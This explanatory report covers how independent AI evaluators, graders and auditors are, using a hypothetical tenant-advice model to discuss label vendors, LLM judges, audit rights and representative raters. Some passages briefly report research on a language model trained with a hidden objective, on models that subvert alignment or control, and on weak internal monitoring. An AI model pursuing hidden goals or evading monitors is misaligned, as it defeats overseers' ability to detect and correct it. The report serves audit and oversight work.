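| A government institute | Dependence on the developer's fees | Political pressure; often voluntary access; possibly hired raters | Public money |

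The table describes organisations, and a more distant organisation doesn't always have more independent raters. A government institute that hired Alder's workers would be less independent of Alder than a second vendor that used its own tenancy lawyers.

In *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, the label vendor Scale AI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, since renamed. The institute would help create the tests and outside organisations would run them. Developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale was independent of the government and of most developers, but it sold training data to some of the companies that might use the service.

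The government can also run the test itself. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has launched a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. This protects well against shared items, but it protects against shared error only if different people labelled the hidden data and the models' training data, so a buyer would still have to ask who labelled the hidden data.

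Non-profit evaluators have a different weakness, because they need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and others have given it access and free use of their models. METR has also assessed models such as DeepSeek-R1 without the developer's involvement. This gives the developer no control over the assessment, but it is possible only after the model is released.

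Donors and careers can also create ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through funding and staff. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor. In his follow-up article, Bak-Coleman imagines a developer offering an evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. Ties like these don't prove that anyone has softened a finding, but checking only who currently employs the evaluator wouldn't reveal them.

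*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, relies mainly on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest because stricter rules have drawbacks. Rotating evaluators means that new people must keep learning the developer's systems, and a compulsory gap between jobs makes recruitment harder. Excluding everyone with a past connection to a leading developer would be impractical because so few people have the expertise.

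The shortage of qualified graders is a weaker excuse for reusing a label vendor's raters when the questions are about housing. Many housing advisers and lawyers can tell whether a reply about a deposit is correct, while few people can assess whether a leading model might sabotage its own safety tests. The advisers and lawyers would cost more than Alder's workers, and the developer might have to wait for them.

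### Automated graders

An LLM judge has no shares or future contracts at stake, so it can look like a cheap way to get an independent grade. RAND, a US research institute, measured the accuracy of such judges in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). Five language models scored open-ended answers that experts had already scored, including 235 school essays and replies to 48 specialised biology questions. The researchers measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so zero would be perfect agreement.

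Given the experts' rubric in a single prompt, GPT-4.1 had an error of 13.4% on the essays and 12.0% on the biology answers. Two groups of three people without relevant expertise had errors of 15.9% and 18.7%. After Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was three points on the essays and 1.5 points on biology, and the biology difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as GPT-4.1 on the essays, but its error on biology was 26.3%, worse than the non-experts'.

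Elaborate methods mostly did worse than the simple one. In a test of how far models had complied with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% with the original rubric to 43.6% when a language model had first rewritten the rubric in a more structured form.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and most came from OpenAI. Newer models may well be more accurate, but RAND's tests might not show it, because some of the remaining error could be in the experts' scores. The comparison with people is also small. Dev and colleagues call it a preliminary pilot and advise developers to check their own automated graders against experts.

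A judge can be this accurate without being independent. School pupils wrote the essays, and Mistral-7B, a model from a different company than any of the judges, wrote the biology answers. So on these two tests, no judge was grading its own answers or a closely related model's. A judge with the same average error could still favour Tern over a rival if Alder's workers had used that judge to draft Tern's training answers. Alder's rubric would also pass Alder's errors on to the judge.

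The strongest argument for automated graders is their price. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost over a thousand times less than the non-experts. At that price, a developer could run five judges from different companies, still pay about 200 times less than for non-experts, and use the savings to have experts check a sample of the grades.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

The best experiment on how payment affects independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year, and the auditor's report goes to the state regulator. The rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors,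 and often paid less than the measurements would have cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
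- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency re-measured a random 20% of readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched those checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a perfect result. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Pollution from the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants.

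Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. This is good evidence that the terms of the job can change what a qualified auditor reports, and it suggests that the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The experiment doesn't show which of the new system's four parts mattered most, because every plant in it got all four together. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. A reform that copied only the common pool might achieve much less than 80%.

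AI evaluation has a similar conflict of interest. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies choose. Random assignment and separate payment should reduce an assessor's temptation to give Tern a generous score to keep the developer as a client.

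These measures would do little about honest mistakes, because a rater who sincerely believes the repainting rule will apply it no matter who pays. Many of the auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, knew or could have found out that their figures were wrong.

The re-checks could catch such a mistake if the people doing them knew the law. Suppose the housing office has tenancy lawyers re-mark 80 of Tern's 400 test answers, chosen at random. If the original raters were wrong on 10% of the answers, the lawyers would expect to find about eight mistakes, and the chance of finding none would be well under one in a thousand. If Alder's own senior staff did the re-marking, they might confirm every mistake. A re-check would prove less about tone or sympathy, because there is no independent measurement to check those ratings against.

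An AI version of Gujarat's audit system would also need someone with the authority to assign graders. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit, or cut off its water and electricity. AI developers mostly choose whether to admit outside evaluators, though that may change. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

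The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the leading developers pay into a common fund, started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A common fund would make it harder for one developer to punish a strict evaluator by withholding payment. But if the industry body controlled the fund, the companies together could still favour lenient evaluators. A random draw could assign Tern to Alder unless the organisers first removed every firm that had supplied Tern's labels.

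### New York City's rule and its enforcement

Of the rules that already apply, New York City's Local Law 144 has one of the clearest definitions of an independent auditor. The law requires employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year. Under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, an auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement, and three things disqualify one:

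- past or present involvement in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with an employer that uses the tool or with the vendor that developed or distributes it;
- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies during the audit.

Suppose Alder had labelled thousands of CVs to train a hiring tool. The ban on past involvement in development would probably disqualify it from auditing that tool, however long ago it did the work. But the rule doesn't define involvement, so Alder could object that it had only supplied material to the developer. A labelling contract that was still running might also count as a financial interest.

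The audit, however, hardly depends on anyone's judgement. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most selected group. If the tool selects 40% of Hispanic women and 50% of the most selected group, the ratio is 0.8. Nobody grades whether the rejected applicants were suitable, so a grader's shared errors can't hide the difference in selection rates. Independence here mainly protects against an auditor who miscounts or picks convenient data. The law defines independence strictly, even though this audit is less exposed to shared error than most.

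In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

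Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that some of the 17 potential violations concerned auditors' independence, but don't say how many. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it wouldn't commit to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had found. Applicants rejected by a tool are unlikely to know who labelled its training data, so a system that relies on complaints will rarely uncover an auditor's conflict of interest.

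The department has become more active since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner with an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. Pricing and subscriptions are also priorities, and it is not yet clear whether he will look closely at auditors.

### Would other rules exclude a label vendor?

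The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, was written for the kind of grading Tern needs. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to December 2025 and describes it as a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, gives examples of how it complies: it refuses funding that depends on the result, doesn't let developers control its work, and discloses its funding and other conflicts.

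Alder could meet all of those conditions by disclosing its label contract. It would still fail the stricter condition on other business that the Forum set in its later open letter, but that letter is a non-binding public appeal.

Five other texts deal with independence in AI or in models generally: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42006, principles for medical devices that use machine learning, and US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on models. They cover different activities, so the last column is written as if each applied to Alder's work on Tern.

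| Text | What it asks for | Would it exclude Alder? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Companies that sign it agree to use qualified independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions for similarly safe models and for failed searches | Not by name; heavy financial dependence on the developer would count against it |
| NIST framework (2023) | Regular assessment involving independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers; voluntary | No |
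| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Impartial certifiers of companies' AI management systems | Not expressly; such certifiers examine procedures and don't grade answers |
| Medical-device principles (2021) | Test data independent of training data, including the patients, sites and methods of collection | Not expressly, though shared labellers could count as a source of dependence |
| US bank guidance (2011) | Validation by people who didn't develop or use the model and have no stake in whether it passes | Probably, although developers could do some of the work under independent review |

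The EU has recognised that "independent" needs a more detailed definition. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about this.

The bank guidance comes closest to dealing with Alder's financial interest, and the medical principles come closest to dealing with shared error, because they cover what the training and test data have in common. Neither deals with both problems, and none of the five mentions the people who supply training labels. If the housing office wants to exclude them, it will have to do so in its own contract with the testing firm. The contract could bar Alder and anyone who worked on Tern's labels from grading, require new guidelines, and forbid any LLM judge that helped write the training data.

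## What must an auditor be able to see?

The housing office could ban Tern's labellers from grading it, but it can't enforce the ban without knowing who they were. An auditor who can only send Tern questions and read the replies can do little more than score the replies. Those scores are often useful. If tenancy lawyers mark 400 new answers, they can estimate how often Tern gets the law right without seeing any of Alder's records. But they can't tell whether the 90% the developer reported earlier came from raters who shared Tern's errors. For judgments of tone or harm, the new grades are only as independent as the raters who give them, and Tern's replies don't show where those raters learned their standards.

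Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how access affects an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things users wouldn't want, and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. One team is too few to show how often questioning fails, and the experiment doesn't show how much the training data helped compared with the model's internals. Searching the data was also unusually helpful because the researchers had planted documents in it describing the reward models' quirks.

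Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss what happened earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, wants to do evaluations inside companies, so it stands to benefit from the argument. The argument still applies well to labels, because labelling is finished before anyone outside the company sees the model.

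### Records that reveal a shared source

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Vendors and subcontractors, with dates | Whether one firm supplied both labels and grades, even at second hand |
| Labelling and grading guidelines, in every version | Whether a rule passed from the labellers to the graders |
| Pseudonymous worker codes | Whether the same people did both jobs |
| Individual grades before averaging | Whether former labellers grade differently from the other raters |
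| The exact model that drafted any labels | Whether the LLM judge, or a close relative, helped to write the training data |
| Discarded labels, raters and test results | Whether someone removed the evidence of disagreement |

An auditor must be able to see earlier versions of the guidelines as well as the latest one. Suppose Tern's labellers worked from version 3, which contained the wrong rule about repainting, and Alder corrected the rule in version 4. An auditor who read only version 4 would find nothing wrong, although Tern still gives the old answer. If the graders' rubric contains a sentence from version 3, typing errors included, the auditor has probably found how the mistake reached the graders.

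A worker code helps only if it is the same across firms. If Alder calls a worker A-117 and Birch calls her B-052, the auditor can't tell from the codes that she worked for both. The firms can instead use a keyed hash, a calculation that turns a secret key and, say, an email address into a fixed string of characters. A third party gives both firms the same key, each firm sends its strings to the auditor, and the auditor counts how many appear on both lists. The auditor shouldn't have the key, because anyone with the key and a list of likely email addresses could identify the workers. The method misses people who registered under two addresses, so an overlap of zero is good evidence, but not proof, that the firms share no workers.

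Averages and majority votes can hide a shared source even when the worker list reveals one. Suppose five raters grade Tern's reply about repainting. Three who used to label for Alder mark it correct, and two housing lawyers mark it wrong. The recorded verdict is "correct", and an auditor needs the individual grades to see that the split follows the raters' background.

Even an honest summary can contain mistakes that an auditor can find only by checking the underlying answers. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company's account of the dangers its models pose, with access to some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, and a single answer matters more in a small sample.

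An auditor needs to see what was discarded, because quality control can remove the wrong people. Vendors commonly drop raters who disagree too often with their colleagues. If eight of Alder's ten raters have learned the wrong rule, the two who know the law will look careless. A log of who was dropped and why would let the auditor notice this mistake. The log should also include whole test runs that were discarded, in case the developer withheld an unfavourable result.

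### A weak audit clause, phrase by phrase

A contract normally binds only those who signed it. The housing office has a contract with its testing firm and perhaps with Tern's developer, but not with Alder or its subcontractors. So the developer has to put audit rights into its own contract with Alder and require Alder to put the same rights into every subcontract. It needs to do this before labelling starts, because afterwards Alder has little reason to agree and may no longer have the records.

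Suppose the developer's lawyers settle for this sentence: "Alder will give the developer's auditor reasonable access to information about the labelling services, on reasonable notice and subject to its confidentiality obligations." Alder could use almost every phrase of this cooperative-sounding sentence to refuse something.

| Phrase | What Alder could refuse | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "the developer's auditor" | An auditor sent by the housing office | An auditor appointed by the developer or by any customer relying on the score |
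| "reasonable access" | Searching the records or questioning supervisors, if Alder offers a video call instead | The right to search and copy listed records and to interview staff |
| "information about the labelling services" | Anything about Alder's grading work | All six kinds of record, for labelling and for grading, at Alder and its subcontractors |
| "on reasonable notice" | Access before Tern's release date | Access within ten working days |
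| "subject to its confidentiality obligations" | Anything that Alder has promised a worker or subcontractor to keep secret | A duty on Alder to obtain permissions in advance, and a duty of secrecy on the auditor |

The sentence also doesn't require Alder to keep any records, so Alder could deliver averaged grades and delete the individual ones the next day without breaking the contract. It sets no consequence for a refusal either. A better clause would set a retention period, such as three years after the last use of the labels, and let the developer withhold part of the fee if records are missing. It could also require the auditor to report the raters' independence as unverified after a refusal, so that the housing office would at least know about it.

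Alder would probably charge more for this because it would have to keep more data, renegotiate with subcontractors and prepare for visits. For routine labelling that never supports a published score, the developer may decide that the vendor's name and the dated guidelines are enough.

### What the auditor may look at and publish

The contract between developer and auditor raises the same problem one level up, and there are real cases of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led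 them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the same conclusion while trusting one of the safeguards too much. The review produced a good result with fairly shallow access. The reviewers read a fuller report than the public one but didn't inspect Anthropic's systems themselves.

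Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The terms had changed by the time of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers advance faster. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

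The deeper access also produced a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that secrecy and limited staff rule out complete openness, so readers have to take some of the evidence on trust. A METR investigation she worked on, for example, published its methods but not its prompts or code. Evaluators can still avoid heavy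 redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

A narrow scope can limit an audit as much as redaction can. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. The work was to cover training, evaluations and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)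 reports that the narrower access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls essential. Without that right, the public might have learned of the narrower scope only from the final report, or not at all. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) had already argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors fell short of its chief executive's pledge of employee-level access. He still welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors. Tern's auditor could avoid a similar dispute by having the contract list the model versions, training stages and records that the audit covers.

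*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a Transluce pilot that comes closer to an audit of grading. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine its alignment evaluations, including their quality and how well they capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce announced the pilot in mid-November, so it is too early to know what the access will achieve. An auditor in that position could ask who graded the test answers and where those graders had worked before.

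### What public buyers and the law can demand

A housing office can ask for audit access in its purchase contract. In March 2025, procurement experts working with the European Commission updated model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The full version, written for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to cooperate with audits by or on behalf of the buyer, and it covers how the supplier labels and prepares data. The clauses are voluntary, and they bind the developer rather than Alder. A buyer who wants worker codes or individual grades should add a clause that names them.

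Recent US federal guidance calls for less. A July 2025 executive order on language models directed officials to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. The White House budget office's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, directs agencies to obtain documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card (a short account of how a model works and where it fails). An agency could collect all of these without learning who labelled the training data or graded the tests.

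Legislation can give authorities access to records that a buyer can't obtain. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and how they labelled it. Once these rules apply, the authorities that supervise the market can also obtain the training and test data. A system that decides who receives housing benefit would count as high-risk, but an assistant that explains deposits probably wouldn't.

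The Act also doesn't usually require an outsider to run the check before a product goes on sale. Fortune (2026) describes an external "conformity assessment" for uses such as lending and social benefits, but for most such uses the Act lets the provider assess itself. Fortune also notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of models with systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. That access is for testing the models and wouldn't include Alder's files.

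### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Workers have good reasons to worry about audits. Many labellers are freelancers, and a list of who graded what could expose their earnings, other clients or views on sensitive questions. Pseudonyms reduce this risk but don't remove it. If only one of Alder's raters knows the tenancy law of a small region, a code attached to those grades still identifies her. EU law also generally treats pseudonymous records as personal data as long as someone can link them back to people. The auditor should therefore receive codes, projects and dates but no names or bank details, combine very small groups, and delete the lists after the comparison. Alder should tell workers about possible audits before they start.

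Trade secrets are a stronger objection for the developer. Its choice of vendors may reveal what it is building, and its guidelines cost money to write. To protect these secrets, the auditor could inspect records on site and take away only the findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" and hopes it will close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. But because the company owns the computers, it may be able to see which files the auditor opens and prepare answers before the auditor asks any questions.

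Tern's auditor could publish a fairly informative result without revealing much that would help a competitor build Tern. For example, it could report how many graders had also written labels, and that those graders passed Tern's answers on repainting far more often than the other graders did.

Outside auditors can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key giving paid access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. That attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near misses and spent more on security.

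METR also limits what its own staff know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. The risk to Tern's developer would be smaller than these cases suggest, because an audit of labels doesn't require a copy of the model. Stealing a list of worker codes would breach the workers' privacy, but the thief couldn't use the list to run Tern.

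### How much access is enough?

An auditor's report is easier to interpret if it states how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues, whose paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of leading AI developers, propose four AI Assurance Levels. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises them:

| Level | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information |
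| AAL-2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews |
| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information, so that auditors can detect possible deception |

The paper urges leading developers to seek an AAL-1 audit immediately and then move to AAL-2. The levels would stop a developer from presenting three weeks of document review as a thorough investigation. They are less suited to detecting shared labels, because they rise with the time spent and with how much of the developer's information auditors can see. An auditor could compare two lists of worker codes within a week, but if only Alder has the lists, an auditor with years of full access to the developer might never see them. A short audit that includes the vendors could therefore give better evidence than a long one that covers only the developer.

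Opinions also differ on what auditors should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that they try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, and warns that outside evaluations may achieve little without the necessary access. Cotra thinks companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and produce new evidence. She may well be right about those claims, but a claim about labels can be precise. One example is "Nobody who wrote or compared Tern's training answers graded this test," which the worker codes could show to be false.

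### Evaluators without an invitation

Some of the people best placed to test Tern will have no contract. A university researcher or a tenants' union might open accounts under invented names and send thousands of paired questions to look for bias. The developer could object that this breaks its terms of service, close the accounts or threaten to sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted a "safe harbor", meaning legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. One speaker, Harley Geiger, pointed out that existing protections for software research cover security testing, and argued that the law should explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful output. Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, described a lack of protection against retaliation.

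Companies that sign the EU code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access, as long as the evaluators keep to conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. This helps evaluators whom a company has accepted, but it may not help the tenants' union.

A safe harbour for testing wouldn't give anyone access to Alder's records. The person most likely to know that labellers have become graders is a worker who has done both jobs, but her non-disclosure agreement may forbid her to mention it. In its contract with Alder, the developer could require that workers be free to answer an auditor's questions despite any confidentiality terms, and that Alder not drop anyone from a project for answering.

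## What changes when raters and red-teamers represent the people affected?

Representative raters, whose make-up matches a stated population, solve a different problem from independent raters. Suppose the worker codes show that nobody who grades Tern ever labelled for Alder. The new graders could still be 20 law graduates who own their homes, while Tern's users all rent and many are pensioners or recent immigrants. Their grades would be independent of the vendor, but they might pass replies that those tenants find insulting or useless. Alder could also recruit a panel that matches Tern's users in age, income and ethnicity, then have it both write the labels and give the grades. That panel would be representative but not independent. Whether an evaluation needs representative raters depends on what the raters are there to do.

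### Applying rules, giving evidence or speaking for the public

In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates three roles for raters. In the role he calls extension, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide on the public's behalf, and the developer has a reason to follow them even when it disagrees. Coyne writes about training labels, but the question of which role raters play also arises for grades.

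Tern's style falls under extension. If the developer wants short replies without jokes, a rater who enjoys jokes should still mark them down, and the developer can overrule a rater who doesn't. A cross-section of tenants would add nothing here. Coyne puts InstructGPT mostly in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them.

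Whether a landlord can charge for repainting after a long tenancy is a question of fact, so the raters need to know the law. Suppose only 30% of tenants know that the landlord can't. A representative panel of 101 tenants, each answering independently, would almost never produce a majority for the right answer, and a larger panel would do worse.

Discovering some facts about harm requires a varied panel, though not a proportional one. A wheelchair user might notice that Tern's advice on viewing flats assumes the tenant can climb stairs. One such rater may be enough to reveal the problem, even if wheelchair users make up a much smaller share of tenants than of the panel. Coyne calls this diversity and distinguishes it from representation.

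The proportion of raters from each group matters when the developer wants to know what a community thinks, for instance whether tenants find a phrase offensive. The raters are then like poll respondents. Their disagreement is part of what the developer is measuring, so a vendor that drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would distort the result.

The authority role suits questions that facts can't settle and reasonable people disagree on, such as whether Tern should ever suggest withholding rent where that is legal but risky. Coyne compares these raters to a "mini-legislature". Their authority depends on their being chosen randomly or representatively, and on the developer agreeing to be bound by their judgments. They lose that authority if the developer selects raters who agree with it.

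Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a company even though it pays them and writes their questions, because governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. This argument works only if the developer does keep its distance, which outsiders can't tell unless it also publishes the verdicts it disliked. Coyne also warns that a company could advertise its raters as the public's representatives while keeping the real decisions for itself, making the raters seem responsible for harm when the company still is.

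He recommends splitting the work by question instead of looking for one panel that can do everything. For Tern, tenancy lawyers could mark the replies for legal accuracy, the developer's own staff could mark them for style, and a sample of tenants could judge whether the replies are respectful.

### How much safety ratings vary with the rater

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that researchers at Google and City, University of London built to measure how much safety ratings depend on who gives them. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the smaller part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 questions about topics including harm, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". The larger part has 990 conversations,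 each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters as unreliable, which left between 13 and 25 people in each of five ethnic groups. About 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe" and 33% "unsafe". People within each group disagreed a good deal. Latino raters agreed with each other most on one measure, and white raters did on two others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of both parts, found that race, gender and age affect ratings in combination. A developer therefore can't predict how Black women will rate from the average for women and the average for Black raters.

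Google's in-house safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and they were stricter than the varied panel. In 30% of the conversations, the specialists found the conversation unsafe and the panel's majority found it safe, while the reverse was true in only 4%. The specialists also write Google's rating guidelines, so their labels may reflect company policy as much as harm.

One reason for dropping a rater was that they gave every conversation the same label. But someone who sincerely found all 350 conversations harmless would look just like someone who wasn't reading them. Aroyo and colleagues accept that separating honest disagreement from carelessness needs more work.

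*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports group differences in a later dataset, DIVE, in which 636 people rated AI-generated images. On a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4, women gave an average of 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77, a difference of about a tenth of the scale. All three age groups averaged 0.96 or 0.97.

The wording of the question can matter about as much as the choice of rater. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image ratings, Latino raters scored harm to themselves at 0.81 on average and harm to other people at 1.20. Raters also agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. The gap between the two scores was smaller for women and for non-white raters. A developer who asks "Would anyone find this offensive?" is collecting guesses about other people and shouldn't report them as the raters' own reactions.

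Group averages like these leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and their geographical background. They measured how much raters differ in overall strictness and how much of that variation their backgrounds explain in a statistical model. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity explained about 5% on average. The raters' cultural zone, a grouping of countries by answers to an international survey of values, also explained about 5%, with a range from 0.4% to 18%. Adding it to the demographics improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. Culture therefore has an effect, but around nine tenths of the variation in strictness is between people whom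 these categories treat as alike.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, reached a similar result with richer information about each person. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed the traits to interact. These percentages aren't comparable with the 5% above because they are shares of all the variation, including the large differences between prompts. Raters who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity didn't predict ratings on their own, but they affected how strongly people reacted to harm to children.

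### HUMAINE, a very large sample from a company that sells samples

The studies above had at most a few thousand raters each. Prolific ran a much larger one, HUMAINE, to find out which chatbots people prefer. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall. The researchers compared 28 models and adjusted the results to match census figures.

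People's preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older people than with younger people.

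Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved the ranks about equally for age, politics and ethnicity, and the larger shift for age is probably real. In DIVE, by contrast, harm ratings of images differed by ethnicity but not by age. The characteristic that matters seems to depend on the question, so a panel balanced for one kind of evaluation may be badly balanced for another.

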